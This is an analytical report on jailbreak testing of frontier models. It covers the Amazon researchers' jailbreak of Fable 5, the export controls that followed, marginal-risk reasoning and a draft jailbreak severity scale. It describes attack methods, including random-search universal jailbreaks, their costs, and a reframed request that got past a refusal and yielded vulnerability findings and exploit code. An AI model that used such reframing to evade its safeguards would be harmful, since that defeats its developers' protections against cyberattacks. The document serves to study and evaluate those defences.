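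For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, for example, the announcement gives a cost of $24, the average spend per jailbreak found. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak. It is $206 if the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of about a hundred only on the promising ones, and $954 if the attacker runs the full test on every candidate. With the eight-request screen, a reliable jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581 in the four domains where the random search found any jailbreaks, which is no longer under $300.

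All three methods rank the models in the same order. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the amounts are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could give only a lower bound. They are 95% confident that, if a jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least about $14,200 to find it. The same bound appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The figure mainly reflects how much testing the researchers did.

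### What "no universal jailbreak found" proves

If all *n* jailbreak attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by *n*, which is known as the rule of three. For example, 300 failures and no successes give 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success, so the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

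The rule applies quite well to Timm and colleagues' random search, because a program drew the candidates independently. They used it to calculate their lower bound on cost. No successes among 1,000 candidates means that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, leaving aside any that the judge missed. But the building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore can't rule out a few hundred thousand universal jailbreaks, although the true number may well be zero.

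If the success rate were at the limit, another 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A test with no successes therefore gives little assurance against attackers who together make as many attempts as the testers did.

For the Fable 5 bounty, 100,000 failed attempts would put the limit at 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. This assumes the attempts were independent, which is doubtful. The participants averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were presumably automated or small changes to earlier ones. We learn little more from a thousand variations on a failed idea than from the first. If the 100,000 attempts contained only 300 distinct ideas, the limit would be 1% per idea.

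Attackers who learn from their failures violate the assumption more seriously, because their chances improve as they go. Suppose exactly one of 400 ideas works and an attacker tries them one by one without repeating any. There is a one in four chance that the first 300 all fail. The rule of three would then put the success rate per attempt below 1%. At a rate of 1%, another 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of success, but this attacker is certain to succeed within them.

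The success rate also depends on the attacker. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of Timm and colleagues' random candidates were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A tester who saw only the random results would have badly underestimated the expert's success rate.

Gray Swan's figures suggest that a minority of skilled people found most of the successful jailbreaks. In one set of results, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 100 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few attempts.

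It is less clear how much attackers gain by learning within a single attack. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their test because of the cost, but noted that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In Franco's tests, adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones, although each adaptive attempt also included more prompts. Most of the successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little. This is some evidence that a program can't defeat every safeguard just by persisting, but a person can come up with a new approach where a program might only reword the old one.

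### Why these tests miss narrow jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, while Franco got it to produce 620 outputs that the judges confirmed as harmful. These results do not conflict, because Franco counted every request that succeeded, even if the same prompt would have worked on nothing else. The 620 outputs also provide little evidence about the safeguards that matter in the Amazon case, because only six concerned cybersecurity and none of those involved developing exploits.

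A test for universal jailbreaks would miss many narrow ones because there are so many tasks to check. Suppose testers spread 300 attempts evenly over 100 tasks, three per task, and all of them fail. By the same reasoning that gives the rule of three, the success rate on any one task could be as high as 63%. To show with 95% confidence that each task's success rate is below 1%, the testers would need 300 failed attempts per task, or 30,000 in all.

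The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because two of the tests have no category for finding vulnerabilities in code, which is what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. The technical cyber requests in Timm and colleagues' test cover stolen credentials, denial-of-service attacks, network intrusion, data theft, malware and gaining extra privileges on a system. Franco's cyber categories include malware, exploit development and ransomware. Artificial Analysis limits its index for now to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which also seems to exclude finding vulnerabilities.

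Safeguards are easier to test with requests that have no innocent purpose, because any real answer is clearly a failure and judges have less to disagree about. With dual-use requests, testers would first have to decide which answers the safeguards should block, and that decision may soon be outdated. Anthropic, for example, relaxed its rule on finding flaws in source code less than three months after releasing Fable 5.

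## What happened when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards?

The export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline less than four days after its public release. Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners |
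| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask the department for its evidence |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
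| 30 June | The department lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The people involved disagree about how serious the finding was, how the government learned of it and whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic has given its side in public posts. Most of the officials spoke to reporters anonymously, and Amazon has said very little.

### What the model produced

The fullest description of Amazon's unpublished report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. She opposed the export controls and signed an open letter against them.

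By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with another request that she considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then carried out several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts.

The researchers knew about the flaws in advance, so they could easily check the model's answers. For the same reason, the report, as Moussouris describes it, does not show Fable 5 discovering previously unknown flaws. The planted flaws test the model's ability better than the catalogued ones, because it could find them only by analysing the code, while it might have read about the catalogued ones during training.

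In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said the vulnerabilities were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify "a number of software vulnerabilities" and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's earlier statement didn't mention this code, although the company had already reviewed the report it believed was behind the directive. Anyone who read only that statement would have thought the model had just pointed out flaws.

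The omission matters because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development. Anthropic may have left out the demonstration because it seemed trivial, and the company still says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Moussouris does not mention an exploit either, though one of the scripts she describes may be the code Anthropic is referring to.

Anthropic also conceded more about the safeguards in its later post. On 12 June, it described a "potential" jailbreak, and a company source told Axios that the jailbreak did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic called it a way to bypass the safeguards, though a minor one.

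The administration seems to have understood the finding very differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, concluded from Moussouris's description that the jailbreak had not unlocked Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help.

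### Which other models could do the same

Anthropic ran the only replication test whose results are public. It gave the results on 30 June, naming these models.

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI, China) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
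| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic says that "many" less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities, but that "every" model it tested could produce the demonstration. Some models may therefore have missed some of the flaws. The demonstration may well have been the easier task, particularly if Anthropic told the models where the flaw was, but it does not say whether it did.

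Anthropic also does not say how many attempts each model had, so some may have succeeded only rarely. It has not published the code or the models' answers, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

The open letter that Moussouris signed supports Anthropic's general claim. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it, and about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. According to Kahn, they wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could all review code for flaws in a similar way. This is the opinion of people who use such models at work, but it is not a second replication, since Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

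Amazon's researchers may have made a comparison of their own, since they also tested Opus. Moussouris does not say how its answers compared with Fable 5's. If the report does include this comparison, it would be a useful check on Anthropic's results. (Even a perfect replication leaves open how much a jailbreak like this one helps an attacker.)

### How the government heard about it

The Information first reported that Jassy had contacted the White House, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that Jassy had told Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had gotten information from Fable 5 that could be used in cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays the Journal's account.

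Other news organisations reported that Amazon was not alone in contacting officials. A single source told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns with senior officials that week, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night, 11 June, to share its report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name those companies or say whether they had evidence of their own.

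According to the most detailed account, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy had not set out to report it to the government, but he mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. When he spoke to Bessent later that day, he said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

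This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in the company, so it had good reason to play down its part in the shutdown. Still, the version fits fairly well with the other reports, since Jassy could have raised the matter in passing during the day and Amazon could have sent the report that night. The accounts differ more on whether Amazon was pressing for action or answering officials who had asked to hear more.

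Amazon's public statement does not resolve any of this. A spokesperson said that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. It is also unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards.

At a congressional hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, about the Journal's report. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but he said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

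### The directive of 12 June

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Herrera and Nolan write that the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

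David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, according to an excerpt in Tom's Hardware, so his account seems to be second-hand. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

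Both sides may be describing the same conversations. Anthropic says it told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have taken this as a refusal.

Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5. An administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both statements may be true, since Anthropic said at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks.

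Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

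US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreign nationals living in America and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Early reports presented the complete shutdown as Anthropic's decision. However, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei had realised complying would effectively mean taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him on a call that night that this was the goal. If so, the government intended from the start to stop Americans from using the models as well.

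The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

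Albergotti reported, citing one source, that suspicions about a China-linked group's access to Mythos were part of the reason for the directive. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. An earlier concern about Mythos would help explain why the directive covered both models even though Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

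### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse.

The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first, although that model had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations on a government-approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

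Meanwhile, Anthropic was working on a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. A US official told Axios that the company's engineers came to Washington wanting to prove they had already resolved everything. The Commerce Department's CAISI and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them.

The controls ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned the next day. In mid-July, S&P Global still said the government had only "partially reversed" the restriction. This may have referred to Mythos 5, since Anthropic had said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

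Anthropic's account of CAISI's role is more flattering than the official's. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This appears to be the only public source for CAISI's view, so we can't confirm what CAISI tested or whether it would describe the safeguards that way.

The two accounts are compatible, since CAISI might have thought that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong overall and still have wanted a better fix for this jailbreak. But they leave very different impressions, because Anthropic's post does not mention that CAISI had reportedly rejected an earlier version of the fix, and the official did not mention any praise for the safeguards.

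### What remains unpublished

Amazon's report should answer several open questions: how many vulnerabilities Fable 5 found, how many of them the researchers had planted, what the exploit demonstration did, and how well Opus performed on the same code.

Reporters have seen Lutnick's 12 June letter, but the government had not disclosed it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* discussed the case. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both reports can be accurate if the letter named a danger, as the export rules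 require, but gave no facts to show it was real. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June what the factual basis was for the military intelligence risk, which technical evaluations the department had relied on, and who had carried them out (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them to the same standard.

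Kessler answered little of this when he testified in July. He said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, and when a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Other departments had not reviewed the directive, and he said the law did not require them to for a letter of this kind. S&P Global's report of the hearing gives no results from any assessment.

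It is also unclear when the government did its testing. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to examine Amazon's findings and acted after the NSA concluded that the safeguards could be stripped away. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any tests done between Jassy's warning and the directive must have taken little more than a day. That is long enough to confirm that a jailbreak works, but probably not to test properly whether other models can do the same.

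## Does a narrow jailbreak give an attacker anything new?

In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that other public models could do what the jailbroken model had done. If that is true, the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard but obtained nothing that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. This counterfactual argument compares what attackers can do with the jailbreak to what they could do without it.

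1. A jailbreak adds to harm only if it lets someone do something they would not otherwise have done.
2. An attacker who cannot jailbreak Fable 5 will turn to the next best tool.
3. Other public models produce the same output for about the same effort.
4. The jailbreak therefore adds almost nothing to the harm attackers can do.

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success with the jailbroken model and a 29% chance with the best alternative. The jailbreak adds one percentage point. Another jailbreak might raise the chance of a different attack succeeding from zero to 5%. The second attack is far less likely to succeed, but its jailbreak adds five times as much risk if the two attacks would do equal damage.

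This difference is called marginal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on it by asking whether AI models add to the risks society already accepts from tools such as search engines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with such a baseline.

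Anthropic's tests are relevant to the third step. The second step is also open to doubt, since an attacker may not know which other model would help, or may give up after a refusal.

### What a replication has to show

A test can easily make a weaker model look better than it is. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the security company AISLE isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased when it announced Mythos, and gave that code to small, cheap models. All eight detected the flagship flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD.

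Sceptics widely cited this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models had a great deal of help, including being told which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Finding the few relevant lines in an entire operating system is a large part of the work of finding a flaw.

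AISLE then built a tool that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with very small models, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of the objection, although AISLE already knew about the flaw when it built the tool. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* points out that Mythos may still be better at building usable exploits.

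A fair replication therefore gives the weaker model the same code and instructions as the stronger one, but none of the stronger one's findings. It also needs to count false alarms, because a model that reports a flaw in every file will flag the real ones too, but an attacker would have to check all the other reports. The number of attempts also matters. If Fable 5 finds a flaw on the first attempt and another model finds it once in 20, the other model's user has 20 answers to sort through.

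Amazon's researchers had chosen the code, so Fable 5 did not have to search far either. Giving other models the same files would be a fair test, as long as nobody told them what Fable 5 had found.

Even a fair replication compares only outputs. To measure what people gain from an AI model, researchers can run a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another uses existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes such trials. It also recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at the steps that hold attackers back, such as discovering unknown flaws or developing complex malware. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

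### The baseline keeps rising

If other models' abilities determine how much a jailbreak matters, the jailbreak will matter less as those models improve. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an idea of how quickly open-weight models are improving. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

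Open models seem to be closest to the frontier on short, self-contained tasks, the kind a narrow jailbreak usually gets a model to do. This makes the counterfactual argument more plausible for narrow jailbreaks than for universal ones. However, AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the difference between the gap on short tasks and the gap on simulated networks is uncertain.

At that pace, a jailbreak that exposed a unique ability in June would have lost much of its value by the end of the year. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities. Until open models catch up, defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A jailbreak that exposes a unique ability shortens the time defenders have to do this.

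A rising baseline can also hide a growing total risk. If a developer compares each model with whatever tools exist at the time, many small increases in risk can add up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that this marginal approach can lead to such "risk creep", and contrasts it with a static baseline, where the developer compares each model with the tools of a fixed date, such as 2023.

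Suppose an attack had a 10% chance of success in 2023, and each of ten successive models adds two percentage points. A developer may release any model that adds less than five points. If each model is compared with the latest tools, all ten pass, and the chance of success rises to 30%. The third model would fail if the comparison were with 2023, because it brings the total increase to six points.

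The Forum's members used different baselines in the safety frameworks it reviewed in June 2025. These frameworks apply to whole models, and some have changed since.

| Developer | Baseline or condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tools available in 2023, for risk before safeguards; may reconsider its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases similar capabilities without comparable protection, but must announce this, remain more protective than the rival and confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
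| Google | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that have not contributed to severe harm |
| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not allow |
| Microsoft | Gain over currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Material gain over public research and existing tools |

Amazon's entry is interesting given its part in the Fable 5 case. The company's cyber threshold for its own models, as the Forum gave it in early 2026, requires help beyond other public tools in discovering "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automating their exploitation. The known, minor flaws that Anthropic described would not come close. (Amazon may have judged its findings differently, and the threshold was not written for jailbreaks.)

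*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do. Anthropic clearly used current AI models as the baseline for the Amazon jailbreak. The same outputs would probably look like a larger gain if compared with the tools of 2023.

Fixing one jailbreak can deny attackers only what they cannot get elsewhere today, so current tools are the right baseline for deciding how urgent the fix is. An older baseline is better for deciding how much hacking help the industry as a whole should make available.

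### If every developer makes the same argument

Suppose three companies' models have the same gap in their safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that closing its own gap would achieve little, because attackers would use the other two models. If all three leave their gaps open for this reason, the attack stays possible, even though together they could have stopped it.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risks. One participant in the discussion thought that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagreed, using an example with three developers and a probability of 80%. We can apply the same numbers to safeguards. If each of three companies independently has an 80% chance of leaving a gap open, an attacker will find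 at least one open gap 99.2% of the time. If one company closes its gap, that falls only to 96%, so the company's marginal contribution is about a thirtieth of the total risk.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, raises further problems. A company can easily overestimate the capabilities of a rival's model or underestimate its safeguards, and then mistakenly relax its own safeguards. Two models with different strengths may also do more harm together than either could alone. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

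Some of these problems are smaller for a narrow jailbreak. A company can compare one output by giving a rival's model the same task, whereas comparing whole models requires estimating everything the rival's model can do. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, rather than using the argument as a reason not to block it.

The objection is a good reason for developers to agree on common minimum safeguards. But it does not show that the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers anything new, and a company that says it gave them nothing new may be right.

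### Easy findings and harder targets

A replication covers only the outputs someone has already obtained. If a jailbreak gets a model to review code at full strength, but researchers try it only on easy code, other models will match every result. The jailbroken model might still find something exceptional in harder code. This worry is reasonable for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

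According to Pogorelec, other models had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs found by the later Mythos 5.2. If a jailbreak gave full access to a similar model and researchers checked a random sample of *n* of its findings, the chance that other models could match all of them would be roughly (5/6)^*n*.

| Findings checked | Chance that other models match all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
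| 17 | Just under 5% |

Even if someone had full access to the model's abilities, a handful of findings would often include nothing special. Amazon's sample was also far from random, because the researchers used flaws they already knew about.

Anthropic replied that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" (Anthropic, 30 June), which describes only the results so far. The technique may have been unable to go further, either because it worked only on requests that looked routine or because the output classifiers would have caught anything more dangerous. A better test would run the jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several rival models on the same code, containing difficult flaws that none of them could have seen in training. If Mythos 5 found flaws that the rivals missed but the jailbroken Fable 5 found no such flaws, that would be good evidence that the technique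 was limited in what it could expose.

### Exploit code and the "borderline" label

Anthropic's rules make no exception for easy exploits in its high-risk category, so its safeguards should have blocked the exploit demonstration. Yet in June Anthropic called the behaviour a "borderline case". That label makes sense only if the demonstration is judged by capability gain rather than by the category of the request. The gain was very small, since every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same.

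## How should the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

In June 2026, Anthropic called the Amazon jailbreak minor while officials treated it as a threat to national security, and the two sides had no common scale for comparing their judgements. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July it published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

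### The four axes

An assessor scores the severity of a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What the assessor estimates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 0: no further at all | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
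| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

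To score capability gain, assessors compare the jailbroken model with tools attackers can already use, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 flaws, but only five are real and it takes an expert to tell which, Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

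Assessors score ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the technique. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to invent can score high on ease if anyone can then use it to produce a working attack, because the months of work count under discoverability instead.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step on the discoverability scale for techniques that testers would find with standard red-teaming effort. The lowest and highest steps can conflict when a researcher privately reports a technique that is very easy to find, since it could score 0 for being confidential or full marks for being easy to find. The full score seems more sensible, because one researcher's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same technique.

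If a researcher publishes a technique, its discoverability score immediately rises to the maximum, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

### From four scores to a level

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Mitchell reports that a score of 0 counts as informational and that the highest totals fall into CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

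Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. For example, if one point on any axis triples the harm, a jailbreak that scores two points higher than another for breadth and one point higher for ease would be expected to do 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much harm. Earthquake magnitudes work in a similar way.

This also helps explain why scoring stops if capability gain is zero. A zero on any other axis is the low end of a range, and the jailbreak may still be dangerous. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability can do harm if that vulnerability is serious. But if capability gain is zero, the attacker has gained nothing, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. Without this rule, a widely shared prompt that got a model to repeat textbook material on every kind of attack would score high on three axes and be rated a serious jailbreak.

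According to Mitchell, Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which gets the highest rating, CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input, gets the lowest, CJS-0, because it comes from common tutorials.

An assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it, and allows for others:

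- One output is serious enough to require a response by itself, such as an unknown, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the technique in the near term.
- The technique becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks.

The first of these matters most for narrow jailbreaks. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth and may also be unreliable, so its total score could be low even if the vulnerability is in very widely used software.

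The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to assign a lower level. But a developer that wanted a low level could still get one by giving capability gain a low score. The rule also prevents a developer from correcting a total that is too high for the actual danger, as it might be for a broad, easy and well-known technique that helps attackers only slightly.

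It is less clear whether an assessor can raise a jailbreak's score once scoring has stopped at CJS-0. A technique might give attackers nothing by itself but become useful when combined with a second one, and Anthropic includes this among its reasons for raising a level. The sensible reading is that the assessor should then score the two techniques as a pair.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data, install ransomware or take control of machines. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10% of all digital assets, from web applications to servers, were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in November 2021. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch that December.

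Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it. The capability gain is then large, and the other three axes count towards the total. The assessor would also have good grounds to raise the level, because Log4Shell was then the kind of flaw Anthropic describes in its first reason for doing so.

If someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a present-day model, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases.

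The example is deliberately simple. Between the two dates, there must have been a period when only some attackers had tools that could find the flaw, or when the tools existed but worked poorly. Most real jailbreaks will probably fall in such a period, where an assessor has to choose between a 0 and a 1.

### The Amazon jailbreak on the same scale

Enough is public about the Amazon jailbreak to score it on this scale. The scores below are illustrative, and other assessors could reasonably choose different ones.

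| Axis | Published facts | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic says three other models found the same flaws and all eight it named reproduced the exploit demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but the published accounts describe much the same kind of task each time | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | The request seems to have been simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts | 1 |
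| Discoverability | Amazon has not published the technique, but Katie Moussouris, who read the report, considers the request ordinary defensive work | 0 or the full score |

The jailbreak is CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero. It would be CJS-0 whatever its scores on the other axes, such as discoverability.

The result changes if an assessor gives even one point for capability gain. The next table keeps breadth and ease at 1 and discoverability at 0.

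| Capability gain | Why an assessor might choose this score | Result |
|---|---|---|
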